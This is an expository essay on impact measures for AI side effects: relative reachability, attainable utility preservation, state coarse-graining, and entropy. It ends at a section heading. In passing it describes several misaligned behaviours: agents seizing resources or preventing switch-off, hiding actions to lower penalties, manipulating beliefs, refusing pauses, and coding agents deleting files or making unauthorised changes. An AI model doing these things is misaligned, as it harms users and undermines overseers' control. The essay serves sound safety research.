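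Krakovna at first preferred the stepwise baseline and later changed her mind. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens the front door to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase and break it. A stepwise measure that looks ahead can penalise the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, but from then on a broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to shut the door. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast about AI safety research, Krakovna said she was not satisfied with any of the existing baselines. The inaction baseline would make the agent shut the door, but a world in which the agent never acted becomes less relevant the longer the agent has been at work.

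Doing nothing is also a poor default for some tasks. An agent driving a car on a winding road would crash if it did nothing, so a stepwise baseline would not penalise it for spilling coffee over the seats. Following the road would be a better default, but a person has to specify it, which is hard to do without referring to the task.

The experiments also relied on human judgement to choose λ. For each penalty in each world, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best score. The agent never saw the scores, but they reflect what the designer really wanted. The results therefore show that a good λ exists in these worlds, but finding one is harder where nobody can score the outcome in advance. On AXRP, Krakovna suggested starting with a λ so large that the agent does nothing and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Lindner, Matoba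 and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that a single reduction might take λ from a value at which the agent does nothing to one that lets it do harm.

Gridworlds also leave out most of what a designer would want an impact measure to ignore, such as air. They contain objects like a box, a belt or a vase.

### A clock in the state

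The critic in the exchange over implicit ontologies said that designers of impact measures must at least remove time from the state. A small example shows the reason for this claim and why it is not quite right.

Suppose that a state consists of a vase, which is whole or broken beyond repair, and a clock that reads 0, 1 or 2. Whatever the agent does, the clock advances by one at every step until it reaches 2, where it stays. This gives six states. The agent starts with a whole vase at 0 and can reach every state except a broken vase at 0.

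This example uses the starting state as the baseline, without discounting. If the agent waits for one step, it has a whole vase at time 1. It can still reach that state, as well as a whole or broken vase at time 2. It can no longer reach two states, a whole vase at time 0 and a broken vase at time 1, so the penalty for waiting is 2/6. If it breaks the vase instead, it loses all three states with a whole vase, so the penalty is 3/6.

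Waiting for a second step brings the penalty for doing nothing to 3/6, the same as for breaking the vase on the first step. A longer clock only delays this. On a clock that runs from 0 to 99, one step of waiting adds a penalty of 1/100, but after fifty steps an idle agent has incurred as large a penalty as one that broke the vase immediately. The fan didn't cause this problem because its blades return to their old positions, whereas the clock never returns to an earlier time.

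If the designer deletes the clock, only two states are left. The penalty is then 0 for waiting and 1/2 for breaking the vase, as one would want.

The inaction baseline gives nearly the same result without deleting anything. After one step, the baseline is a whole vase at 1. An agent that waited is in this state and gets a penalty of 0. An agent that broke the vase can no longer reach a whole vase at 1 or a whole vase at 2, so its penalty is 2/6. Time passes in both the baseline and reality, so its passage adds no penalty. Oddly, the penalty for the same broken vase still falls to 1/6 when the clock reaches 2, because fewer states lie ahead.

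So the critic was wrong to say that a designer has to remove time from the state. But with the alternative, the agent has to predict what would have happened if it had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues gave the agent in their gridworlds a perfect model of the environment for this purpose. Such a prediction takes only computation in a room without people, but if people are present, the model would have to predict what they would have done without the robot, and that is information about people.

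### A speck of dust in the state

We can replace the clock with a speck of dust that settles during the agent's first step and never moves again. It settles on the left if the agent stays still and on the right if the agent does anything else. There are four states, since the vase is whole or broken and the speck is on the left or the right.

Under the inaction baseline, the vase is whole and the speck is on the left. From there the agent can reach two states, both with the speck on the left: one with the vase whole and one with it broken. If the agent instead makes a harmless movement, such as raising an arm, the speck ends up on the right for good. The agent can then reach neither of those states, and its penalty is 2/4. If it breaks the vase, the speck also ends up on the right, and the agent loses the same two states. The measure now penalizes raising an arm as much as breaking a vase.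 If the designer leaves the dust out of the state, the penalties go back to 0 for raising an arm and 1/2 for breaking the vase.

The same thing happens whenever acting makes unreachable every state that the agent could have reached after doing nothing. *C*(*s*; *y*) is then 0 wherever *C*(*b*; *y*) is not, and the penalty reduces to the average reachability from the baseline, which is the same for every act. No choice of λ can help, because the agent never moves if λ is large and breaks the vase whenever that is convenient if λ is small. Lindner and colleagues describe the same dilemma for chaotic environments, where tiny disturbances grow into large differences.

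The speck distorts the penalties this much only because it doesn't always move when the agent first acts. If it did, whenever that first act came, an agent that had just raised its arm would have lost only one state, and its penalty would be 1/4, compared with 2/4 for breaking the vase.

Real environments are full of small details that an agent can't restore once they change. Filan has argued that, at the level of fundamental physics, switching on a computer to do anything important greatly changes the world's trajectory through phase space, the space of all possible positions and momenta of its particles. Heat from the computer disturbs the air, which changes the weather. People then do things at different times, meet different people and have different children. Krakovna has similarly described a chaotic world as one where every action, including inaction, is irreversible and leads to a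 branch with different states. The inaction baseline doesn't solve this problem, because it cancels only changes that would have happened anyway, and these changes happen because the agent acted.

### Reasons to ignore the dust

The measure's results therefore depend mostly on ignoring the dust. The measure is free of selection by human interests only if there is a reason to ignore the dust other than that nobody cares where it is.

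Size is a bad guide to which effects matter, even though it would give the right answer for dust. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the field, imagines an AI that calculates that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, killing every human being would be trivial in comparison. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the mass of its waste. The penalty favors a reaction that releases a little poison over one that releases a lot of oxygen.

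Another possible reason is that the agent, like a person, can't see the dust. But Krakovna points out that poisonous gas can be hard to perceive too, so a designer may not want to limit an agent to human senses. A more capable system might also refine its own description of the world, and Lindner and colleagues note that its designers would then no longer control how detailed that description is.

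The abstractions in the previous section don't help much either. Bisimulation drops the dust only if the reward is already independent of it. The control-based method of Lamb and colleagues would keep the dust, since the speck's position is strong evidence of what the agent did. Dropping every feature that affects nothing else would remove the dust in the example, but it would also remove the vase, and in a chaotic world it would remove neither.

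Krakovna and colleagues have a version of their measure for worlds too large for an agent to return to exactly the same state, which gives the agent credit for reaching a similar one. If states that differ only in their dust count as similar, the problem disappears. But unlike the basic measure, this version requires a distance between states. The ugly duckling theorem applies to that distance, so someone has to decide that dust counts for little and cracks in vases count for a lot.

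Predictability is a more promising criterion. When people talk about side effects, Naiff and Goel observe, they usually mean effects that someone could have predicted to some extent. Raising a finger may change the weather, or delay a conception by seconds and so change who is born, but nobody blames the person who raised it. Following earlier work by Armstrong and Levinstein, Lindner and colleagues suggest that a measure should compare probabilities instead of two particular histories. It would compare the probability of each state given what the agent did with its probability given the baseline, averaging over all disturbances that don't come from the agent. Suppose draughts blow the speck left or right with equal probability, whatever the agent does. Each position then has probability 1/2 in both cases, so the speck adds nothing to the penalty, even though nobody specified that dust is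 unimportant. The broken vase still adds to the penalty.

Of these proposals, this one best answers the critic, but it solves only part of the problem. Lindner and colleagues wrote in 2021 that, to their knowledge, nobody had turned the idea into a working measure. It also removes only what the agent can't predict. The original speck always goes to the right when the agent moves, so the agent can predict it and still counts it. The same is true of the shift in the planets' orbits. An agent with a better model of the air would have to count more of the dust.

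Exempting **butterfly effects**, the large and distant results of tiny changes, also carries a risk. Krakovna worries that an agent might cause them on purpose. In her example on AXRP, an agent gives Charlie apricots for breakfast, although Charlie wanted biscuits, because this will change how Charlie votes. An agent that plans this must be able to predict it, so a measure that used the agent's own predictions ought to penalise it. But the same measure would also penalise the agent for any breakfast whose remote consequences it could foresee, even if it didn't intend them. Krakovna considered two other remedies. One is to limit the agent's ability to predict, which makes it less useful. The other is to make its behaviour easier for people to understand, so that someone would ask about the apricots, but she wasn't sure this would work.

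The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues gives a reason for caring about reachability in the first place. Side effects matter, on this account, because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place, such as putting flowers in the vase. The agent therefore earns an extra reward for being able to reach a future goal state, but no more than it could have earned from the baseline. If it needs *n* steps from its actual state and *m* steps from the baseline, and γ is the discount factor, the reward is the smaller of γ^*n* and γ^*m*. Its loss compared with the baseline is

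γ^*m* − min(γ^*n*, γ^*m*) = max(γ^*m* − γ^*n*, 0)

which is the discounted form of relative reachability again. In a world without chance, the two methods create the same incentives.

This is a good reason to protect the vase, but it relies on what people will want. Krakovna and colleagues then treat every state as an equally likely goal, which discards the information about people needed to distinguish the vase from the dust. In the dust example, half of all possible future tasks require the speck to be on the left, even though nobody would ever set such a task.

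On AXRP, Krakovna said that the state representation should be "as coarse as possible", provided that it still captures the differences that matter to the human reward function. She hoped that a household robot trained on tasks set by people would learn suitable features by itself, and that designers could then define the penalty over those features. Nobody would have to list the features by hand, but people would still choose the training tasks.

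Filan held a similar view but was less hopeful. He found it hard to see how an impact measure could work in the real world without a representation “very close to the representation humans use to determine the value of different worlds”. He suspected that getting one would take about as much human input as teaching a system human values directly, which would make the impact measure unnecessary. He called this more of an impression than a belief. Another participant in the same online discussion said relative reachability had shown them “how value-laden the ontology needs to be” before a statistical measure on states means anything. They suggested that researchers might therefore train an ontology by asking people how different two scenarios are, instead of which one is better.

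Krakovna replies to the problem of chaos that an agent can preserve options even when it can't preserve states. If one of the options is having a whole vase somewhere, breaking the vase removes that option in every branch, however else the branches differ. In the dust example, suppose the measure counts four options instead of four complete states: the vase whole, the vase broken, the speck on the left and the speck on the right. Raising an arm now loses only the speck on the left, for a penalty of 1/4. Breaking the vase loses both that option and the whole vase, for a penalty of 2/4. The two acts again receive different penalties, even though the dust is still in the example.

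Krakovna's reply depends on which other options are on the list. With a thousand such specks there are 2,002 options, and the penalty is 1000/2002 for raising an arm and 1001/2002 for breaking the vase. A λ small enough to let the agent raise its arm would hardly discourage it from breaking the vase. Krakovna therefore made her reply conditional on finding a set of options that irrelevant factors don't dominate, and she doubted that randomly chosen goals would provide one.

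## Attainable utility preservation: measuring impact through the agent's options

Krakovna replied to the problem of chaos that an agent can preserve options even when it can't preserve states. Alexander Turner, then at Oregon State University, had already based an impact measure on this idea. He called it **attainable utility preservation** (AUP) and presented it with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which it never has to pursue, and penalises it for changing how well it could pursue them.

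### How the penalty works

Each auxiliary goal is a reward function. Its **attainable utility** is the largest discounted sum of reward the agent could expect if it dropped its task and pursued only that goal. The agent works out this number for the action it is considering and again for doing nothing on this step. Its reward for the action is then

*R*(*s*, *a*) − (λ/*N*) Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

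where *R* is the task reward, *N* is the number of auxiliary goals, *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the attainable utility of goal *i* once the agent has taken action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ stands for doing nothing.

Suppose one auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step on which a vase is whole, another gives 1 for every step on which it is broken, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the robot waits, it can still get 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10, on the first goal. On the second it can get 9, because breaking the vase would take a step. If it breaks the vase now, it can get 0 on the first goal and 10 on the second. The changes are 10 and 1, which average 5.5, so the penalty is 5.5 times λ.

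The gain of 1 on the second goal counts towards the penalty, whereas relative reachability ignores gains. Turner includes them because he worries most about an agent that becomes too powerful. An agent that seizes money or computers, or makes sure that nobody can switch it off, gets better at pursuing almost any goal, so very different goals call for these same first steps. This is called **instrumental convergence**.

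If that is right, the content of the auxiliary goals may hardly matter. A large change in the agent's power would affect how well it could achieve even goals that mean nothing to anyone, so the designer could choose the goals at random, without using human preferences. In the first experiments, Turner and his co-authors did this by giving every state of a small gridworld a random reward between 0 and 1. In the gridworld with the box that can get stuck in a corner, about five such goals were enough for good behaviour.

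### Observations in place of states

In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, Turner argues that when people call an event a big deal, they usually mean that it changes how well they can get what they want. He thinks he and others were wrong to ask how much the world changes instead. Being locked in a room or failing a crucial exam can matter a great deal, though it alters hardly any objects. A participant in the discussion gave an example of the converse. Moving someone's pile of money from the Moon to Alpha Centauri is an enormous physical change, but it makes no difference to the owner, who couldn't reach it in either place.

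Turner thinks an AUP agent therefore doesn't need most of what relative reachability requires in the real world: a description of the world fixed in advance, a way to infer the world's state from what the agent observes, a distance between states, and a decision about which states matter. Designers can define the auxiliary goals directly on sequences of actions and observations. The agent then needs only a model that predicts its observations, and designers don't have to define objects such as vases for it.

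This does simplify the problem, but the sensors then determine the coarse-graining. One critic constructed a case where that goes wrong. An agent is playing Go online against a friend, and one auxiliary goal is to win the game, as shown by the moves on the screen. The agent irreversibly replaces the friend with a simple Go program and leaves the friend's name on display. It can no longer beat the friend, but it can still produce the screens that count as a victory, so the penalty registers no loss. Turner answered that this goal never included a check on who the opponent was, and that a goal with one would register the change. That is fair, but someone has to think of the check and make sure the agent can't fake it.

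Turner also accepts that an ontology can't be "ridiculous", for instance by treating everything as a single state, but holds that any ontology will do if it can represent what one cares about. Krakovna argued that this condition reintroduces human preferences. AUP gives the same results under different state descriptions only if each description is detailed enough to express what people want, and a designer who uses no information about human preferences can't tell whether a description is detailed enough.

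### A random goal in SafeLife

The early gridworlds had a few dozen states. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) introduced a much larger test environment in *SafeLife 1.0* and thought that neither relative reachability nor AUP was ready for it. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then tried AUP in that environment.

SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that come to life, survive or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. An agent moves around the grid and can create or destroy living cells next to it. It can disturb a pattern just by approaching, because cells next to it don't come to life or die on their own. In three of the four tasks, the agent earned reward for keeping grey cells in marked areas, and in the fourth for removing red ones. The levels also contained green patterns, which didn't affect the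 task reward. A separate score, hidden from the agent, measured how much the green cells at the end differed from those that would have been there without the agent.

SafeLife has billions of states, so an agent would need far too much experience to learn a goal that gave each state its own random reward. Turner and colleagues instead had the agent act at random for 100,000 steps, then used the resulting pictures to train an autoencoder, whose encoder compressed each picture into a single number. Making that number high became the only auxiliary goal, and nobody chose what the number should represent. Over the next million steps, a network learned how well the agent could pursue this goal. Over the last 3.9 million, the agent learned the task itself with the penalty applied, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. One task needed a longer schedule, and another needed practice on easier levels first.

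The table compares the trained agents with agents that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Grey cells, easy levels | 28% | Higher |
| Grey cells, more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Grey cells, with yellow cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |
| Red cells | About 75% | About the same |

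Turner and colleagues also tried a simpler penalty, based on the number of cells that differed from the start of the level. In the three tasks where little changed by itself, this penalty protected the green patterns about as well as AUP or better, though the agent earned less reward. In the task with the yellow cells, the agent wandered and usually earned nothing. These results support Krakovna's reply only slightly, because the simpler penalty used the starting state as its baseline, which is the weakest choice. They did not run relative reachability, since estimating it directly means considering every pair of states.

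It is unclear why a single random goal worked. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying a pattern makes most goals harder to achieve, so almost any one goal can be used to detect the loss. But four or eight goals did worse than one, which surprised them because more goals had helped in the small gridworlds. The penalty may also have helped the agent learn its task for some unrelated reason. The researchers tested the agents on their training levels. Side effects tended to rise with the number of levels, but stayed below those of agents without a penalty. When λ became too large, the agent stopped moving.

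Human choices entered this experiment in at least three places. The encoder learned from the rendered game screen, a picture a human player could use. Turner and colleagues shrank it by averaging neighbouring pixels and kept brightness but not colour, so the goal could not depend on finer detail. An encoder that has to reconstruct pictures from one number also tends to keep information about whatever changes many pixels.

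The largest part of the selection comes from the game's design. The smallest object is a cell, and the game has nothing like air or dust. Its makers also decided that the agent should leave green patterns alone. These patterns are easy to destroy, so harm and lost options mostly coincide. The same agent would have protected the green cells just as carefully if the makers had decided that nobody cared about them.

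However, the experiment did well at avoiding the hazards that Kumar and Garrabrant describe. Neither the encoder nor the auxiliary goal contained anything that would help a system predict or manipulate a person. People had selected the distinctions, mostly by designing the game, without telling the agent anything about themselves.

### Twenty billion questions

An earlier proposal kept the comparison of worlds and tried to choose the coarse-graining openly. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, compare the world in which someone has switched an AI on with the world in which nobody has. To give the second world a non-zero probability, they suggest sending the start signal through a wire in an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of interrupting it. Let *X* be the event that the signal gets through. The AI's utility is its goal minus a multiple of a penalty,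 and one version of the penalty is

max over *w* of |P(*V*_w | *X*) − P(*V*_w | not *X*)|

where *V*_w is a long list of measurements of a possible world *w*. Two worlds with the same measurements count as the same. The AI pays for making some combination of measurements much more or less likely than it would otherwise have been.

Armstrong and Levinstein's example variables are the air pressure in Dhaka, the average brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They call the method "twenty billion questions" and think that a superintelligent AI would require millions or billions of such variables. The AI estimates the probabilities itself, so nobody has to measure the variables. The definitions can also be rough. "The Shanghai closing numbers" could just mean the signal on a certain wire, even in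 a world without a stock exchange.

The designers choose the list, and Armstrong and Levinstein warn that they must choose carefully. They can't include the AI's own electricity consumption, because it would immediately reveal whether the AI was on. They could include the surrounding county's consumption, provided the AI's share is too small to distinguish from noise. They also have to divide continuous quantities such as pressure into sensible intervals.

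But the designers don't need to value what they list. They can include Io's rotation, which hardly anyone cares about, because an AI that rebuilt the solar system would probably disturb it. The list therefore depends much less on human interests than a list of furniture does, though it still reflects human senses and scale, since its examples are all quantities that people already measure. The drawback is that it detects only large upheavals. A robot could break every vase in a house, and probably kill the owner, without affecting the air pressure in Dhaka. To detect such harms, the designers would have to add variables specifically because they care about them.

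The same paper contains a forerunner of AUP. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest taking a large set of utility functions and requiring that whether the AI is on make little expected difference to any of them. They want this set to include roughly everything humans might care about, and they propose that the AI or another superintelligence could select it. Turner tries to avoid this step by using random goals.

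### Air molecules and a bucket of water

Krakovna doubts that random goals would work in the real world. If a goal assigns a random value to each complete state of the world, nearly all the variation in those values will come from details like the positions of air molecules. The agent would then be trying to preserve its ability to produce particular arrangements of air molecules.

The example with the vase and the speck of dust shows this on a small scale. Suppose each random goal gives every state a value between 0 and 1, and the attainable utility of the goal is the value of the best state the agent can reach and stay in. If the designer leaves the dust out of the description, raising an arm doesn't change attainable utility, and breaking the vase changes it by 1/6 on average. With the dust included, the average change is 4/15 for raising an arm and 1/3 for breaking the vase. AUP still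 penalizes breaking the vase more, which relative reachability did not, but the penalty for the harmless movement is now four fifths as large.

Turner replied that the version of AUP he proposed for the real world does not reward states, so arrangements of air molecules alone would not drive its behaviour. This helps if the agent's sensors can't detect the dust. If they can, a random goal defined on observations will depend mostly on whatever makes up most of the observations, which in a video of a room may be flickering light.

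He also asked what would happen if the only auxiliary goal were the agent's own survival. Krakovna agreed that her objection doesn't apply to this goal, since it isn't random. The goal also doesn't describe anything people value, so it looks like a human-free measure of the agent's power. But breaking a vase barely affects a robot's ability to survive, so a penalty based on this goal alone would hardly discourage the robot from breaking one.

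Turner might not count that as a failure. He thinks the point of limiting impact is to stop an agent from taking away people's power to get what they want, and that arguments about molecules and vases distract from that. Krakovna wants a measure that also prevents ordinary damage. The case for random goals is much stronger for Turner's aim than for Krakovna's.

Stuart Armstrong, who devised the low-impact AI with Levinstein, raised a difficulty that remains even if the agent ignores individual molecules. A bucket of water stands beside a swimming pool, on the robot's shortest path. If the robot kicks it, the water mixes with the pool and nobody can get it back. On AXRP, Krakovna explained that people may not care if the water is ordinary, but will care if it is special. For example, it might have sentimental value. The physical event is practically the same in both cases, so a measure with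 no information about human preferences has to give both the same penalty.

Turner answered that kicking the bucket would disturb most attainable utilities, so the robot would walk around it, and that leaving a worthless bucket alone does no harm. Armstrong replied that the robot sometimes has to kick it. Almost every action irreversibly destroys something that some possible goal would value, so a robot that never took such a risk would never do anything.

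Krakovna saw two ways to give the robot the missing information. If it has to put out a fire at the other end of the pool, the designer can set a low λ, which makes the bucket matter less compared with the task. If the water is precious, the designer can give more weight to the states or auxiliary goals that involve it. Armstrong agreed. He thought a measure needs some human preferences but not all of them, since people with very different values can agree on what counts as low impact.

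### Objectivity, safety and usefulness

Turner wanted an impact measure that makes no use of human values because designers need the measure in case their attempt to teach the AI those values fails. A measure based on the same attempt could fail along with it. He added that a measure that reliably detected bad changes would itself solve the alignment problem, because designers could have an AI minimise whatever it detected.

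Shah suspects that no impact measure can be objective, meaning independent of human values, and also prevent every catastrophic plan while leaving the AI able to do useful things. An objective measure can easily meet one of the other two conditions. If the most an agent can earn from its task is 1, a penalty of 1.01 for any action other than doing nothing is objective and safe, but the agent will never do anything. With no penalty, the measure is still objective and the agent is useful, but not safe. Shah said that he had no proof, but he expects anyone who proposes a measure to explain how it avoids this conflict.

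Turner thought this too pessimistic, since people had made similar claims about problems that AUP then solved, and he had spent only a few months on the method. He also pointed out that AUP takes some account of human wishes without anyone supplying them. If people dislike what the agent is doing, they may switch it off, which would stop it from pursuing its auxiliary goals. AUP therefore gives a high penalty to actions likely to get the agent switched off.

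Shah liked this effect but saw two problems. It can make the agent avoid what people object to but can't make it do what they want, such as stopping an asteroid. AUP also becomes less objective the more it relies on the effect. The effect is a further problem for anyone who wants to avoid human models, because to calculate the penalty, the agent must predict what its overseers will notice and how they will respond. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to keep this information from the agent. An agent that has it could also lower the penalty by hiding what it does.

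Turner suggested, with low confidence, that designers may have to choose two of three properties: a large effect on the world, no ontology, and few or no assumptions about values. AUP would give up the large effect, letting an agent do small useful things without a ready-made description of the world or of what people want. He thought that an agent given an ontology might have large good effects and still avoid catastrophes, without much information about human preferences. Another participant said they would be surprised if this were true, because the difference between an acceptable failure and an unacceptable one is itself a matter of values. For example, a self-driving car crash is a tragedy, but it is a different kind of failure if the car deliberately covers up the crash.

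Armstrong and Levinstein had looked for a way to get a large effect from low-impact AIs. In their example, an asteroid is heading for Earth and a laser could deflect it. One AI calculates the laser's horizontal coordinate and another the vertical. Each has to keep its impact low on the assumption that the other is off, in which case the laser would miss whatever coordinate it gave. Both therefore give the right answer, and the laser hits. This needs no general theory of human values, but people have to specify the one large effect they want, and the method fails if either AI can tell that the other is running.

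Krakovna accepts Shah's conclusion but thinks it matters less than it seems to. On AXRP she said that a measure probably can't be both useful and free of human values. She thinks the better test is whether designing the measure takes less information about human preferences than teaching an AI human values in full. A separate penalty might also be easier for people to inspect than a single reward function that combines everything. Partial information might be enough because, as one commenter on Turner's work suggested, small errors in the auxiliary goals may do little harm, whereas optimising a slightly wrong goal could be catastrophic.

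Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, show where such information would go. They imagine a person who has a true goal and will reveal it later. Until then, the agent knows only a probability distribution *D* over possible goals. If the person reveals the goal with a fixed probability *p* at each step, the agent does best by maximising

(1 − *p*) · E[*R*(*s*)] + *p* · E[*V*_R(*s*)]

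where *V*_R(*s*) is the most discounted reward the agent could collect from state *s* if the goal were *R*, and both averages are over the goals in *D*. The agent also discounts later rewards more steeply than before, by a factor of 1 − *p* per step. The first term rewards it for doing what the person probably wants now, and the second for remaining able to do whatever the person turns out to want.

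All the information about humans is in *D*. If *D* gives every state the same chance of being the goal, the result is approximately Krakovna's method of considering future tasks, which doesn't distinguish between vases and dust. If the designer knows that people sometimes want flowers in a vase and never want dust in a particular place, *D* can include that. The formula doesn't determine how much the designer needs to know.

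### Preferences that people leave in a room

*The Implicit Preference Information in an Initial State* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) proposed filling in *D* from the state of the room when the robot starts work. People have usually been acting in that room for a long time, so its state partly reflects what they want. In Turner and colleagues' summary of the idea, if a busy room contains unbroken vases, people must have gone out of their way to avoid them, and the robot should too.

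The method applies Bayes' rule. Let θ be a possible set of human preferences, written as weights on features of the room such as the number of broken vases, and let *s*₀ be the state in which the robot finds the room. Then

P(θ | *s*₀) ∝ P(*s*₀ | θ) · P(θ)

To find P(*s*₀ | θ), the system estimates what a person with preferences θ would probably have done over some earlier period, and how often that would have led to the present state. Suppose someone has crossed the room ten times, and the shortest path goes through the vase. A person who didn't care about the vase might have taken that path half the time, so the vase would have survived with a probability of (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. If the person cared, it would certainly have survived. A robot that initially assigned equal probability to the two possibilities should, on seeing the vase intact, put the odds that the person cares at 1,024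 to 1.

The dust gets no such protection. If people never tried to control where the speck landed, its position is equally probable under every θ, so the robot learns nothing from it. This is a better reason to ignore dust than its size or invisibility, and designers don't have to specify it. Shah and colleagues tested the method in small, purpose-built gridworlds and found that the starting state could reveal both side effects to avoid and how people wanted things arranged.

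It can't reveal preferences that have left no trace. If someone put the bucket beside the pool this morning, and nobody has had a reason to walk that way since, the fact that it's still upright is no evidence that the water is precious. A designer also has to supply the features, so a robot whose feature list omits vases can't infer that people want them intact.

Krakovna cites this method as one that plausibly meets her test, since it gets something like an impact measure from the starting state with no human input, such as ratings of behaviour or answers to questions. But it works by simulating people, which requires a model of how people with given preferences behave, and that is clearly a human model. The method demands little effort from people, which is what Krakovna counts, but it would be among the more worrying options for Kumar and Garrabrant, who count how much information about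 people the system ends up with.

### Recent measures and language-model agents

Some recent work keeps the form of AUP. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) compares each action with doing nothing across several value functions that the agent imagines, but penalises only the losses. Other researchers object that AUP protects only the agent's own options (*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, 2026). A robot can keep all its own options while taking away somebody else's.

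*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) measures people's options instead. It defines a person's power as the ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. Almost any condition a person might want counts as a goal, so the system doesn't need to learn which goals people actually have. This removes much of the selection by human interests, but the calculation needs more information about people, including what they know about the AI's actions and how they expect others to behave. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) lists some unwelcome incentives that the AI may have as a result, including incentives to manipulate people's beliefs and sometimes to refuse to be paused.

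Wentworth anticipated part of this in his comment on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, using the example of people who care about the happiness of ghosts. A system that protects what these people expect to be able to achieve can do so by letting them believe that many ghosts are happy. If the system instead protects what they can really achieve, it is unclear what that means for ghosts. Turner added the case of a driver who is about to realise that the car is heading for a cliff. A system that protects the driver's own estimate of their prospects has an incentive to distract the driver.

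For agents built on language models, researchers have mostly described the state in terms of files, records and permissions. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) tests coding agents for "harmful success", where the agent completes a harmless task but also deletes unrelated files, weakens access controls or corrupts data. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) uses 201 office tasks and counts any change the user had not authorised. Eleven leading models made such changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of runs that achieved the goal. On tasks with unambiguous instructions but hidden traps, the rate still averaged 8.4%.

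The problem of dust does not arise for these descriptions, because people built the environment out of things they use. A file system records which files exist and who may open them, but not the positions of electrons in the disk. Human interests shaped what gets recorded long before anyone thought of an impact measure, and the limits on what the user authorised narrow the description further according to those interests. The approach is sensible for office software, but it does not help a robot in a room, where nobody has sorted the world into records.

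*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) goes beyond measurement and adds an explicit penalty. Its agents could do each other favours, which sometimes harmed an absent team. In situations designed as traps, penalising the harmful favours reduced the rate of harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. The rate of favours also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of the agents that had asked for help fell by the same amount. The penalty depends on knowing which favours harm the absent team, so the experimenters had already decided what counts as a bad effect.

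Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep AUP's formula almost unchanged but replace the attainable utilities with scores from a group of overseers, which may be smaller language models or simple safety checks. The penalty for an action depends on how far its scores differ from those of a cautious default, such as doing nothing. Their method also adjusts λ while the agent works, raising it after a harmful outcome and lowering it slightly after a harmless one, so that the long-run rate of harm approaches a target chosen in advance. No one has to guess a safe λ before the agent starts, but someone has to decide after each action whether the outcome was harmful, and the agent will cause some harm before λ is high enough.

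## Entropy and decoherence: coarse-graining in fundamental physics

Every impact measure described so far needs someone to decide what counts as a change. Physics seems to avoid this choice, because its basic equations have no terms for vases or owners. The critic who called every practical ontology human allowed that quantum field theory might be an exception. But to build a penalty from physics, a designer needs more than equations of motion. The designer also needs a measure of how much has changed and a way to tell an object from its surroundings. Entropy is the obvious candidate for measuring change, and a process called decoherence may separate objects from their surroundings.

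### Two gases and a wall

A **microstate** of a gas is a complete physical description of it, which in classical physics means the position and velocity of every molecule. A **macrostate** is the group of all microstates that share certain large-scale properties, such as volume, temperature and pressure. Macrostates are therefore the groups of a coarse-graining, and the **entropy** of a macrostate measures how large its group is:

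*S* = *k* ln *W*

Here *W* is the number of microstates in the group and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin (J/K). Positions and velocities vary continuously, so physicists can't count classical microstates and instead use the volume that the group occupies in phase space. According to Dieks (2012), Boltzmann's idea was that the logarithm of this volume corresponds to the entropy calculated from heat and temperature.

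Suppose a wall divides a box into two equal halves, with one mole of neon on the left and one mole of argon on the right, at the same temperature and pressure. Someone removes the wall and the gases mix. Each neon molecule now has twice as much room, so *W*, the number of possible arrangements of the *N* neon molecules, grows by a factor of 2^*N*, and the neon's entropy rises by *Nk* ln 2. For one mole this equals *R* ln 2, where *R* is the gas constant, 8.31 J/K per mole. The argon gains the same amount, so the total increase is 2*R* ln 2, or about 11.5 J/K.

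If both halves contain argon, the entropy doesn't rise. The molecules still cross the middle, but putting the wall back restores the original macrostate, with one mole of argon on each side at the same temperature and pressure.

The American physicist J. Willard Gibbs noticed in the 1870s that the entropy increase doesn't depend on how different the two gases are. Mixing them adds 11.5 J/K even if they are almost identical, but adds nothing if they are exactly alike. Textbooks call this the **Gibbs paradox** and usually credit quantum theory with resolving it, because quantum theory treats particles of the same type as indistinguishable.

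Jaynes (1992), in *The Gibbs Paradox*, argues that Gibbs had already explained the paradox without quantum theory. Restoring the initial state after neon and argon mix requires work, because every molecule has to return to its own half. When both halves contain argon, no molecule has to return to its original half. The entropy of mixing drops from 11.5 to zero because "restore" means something different in the two cases, even if the molecules move in the same way. *Classical Resolution of the Gibbs Paradox from the Equal Probability Principle* (2026) also resolves the paradox within classical physics, and interprets entropy as a measure of ignorance instead of disorder.

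### What an experimenter can control

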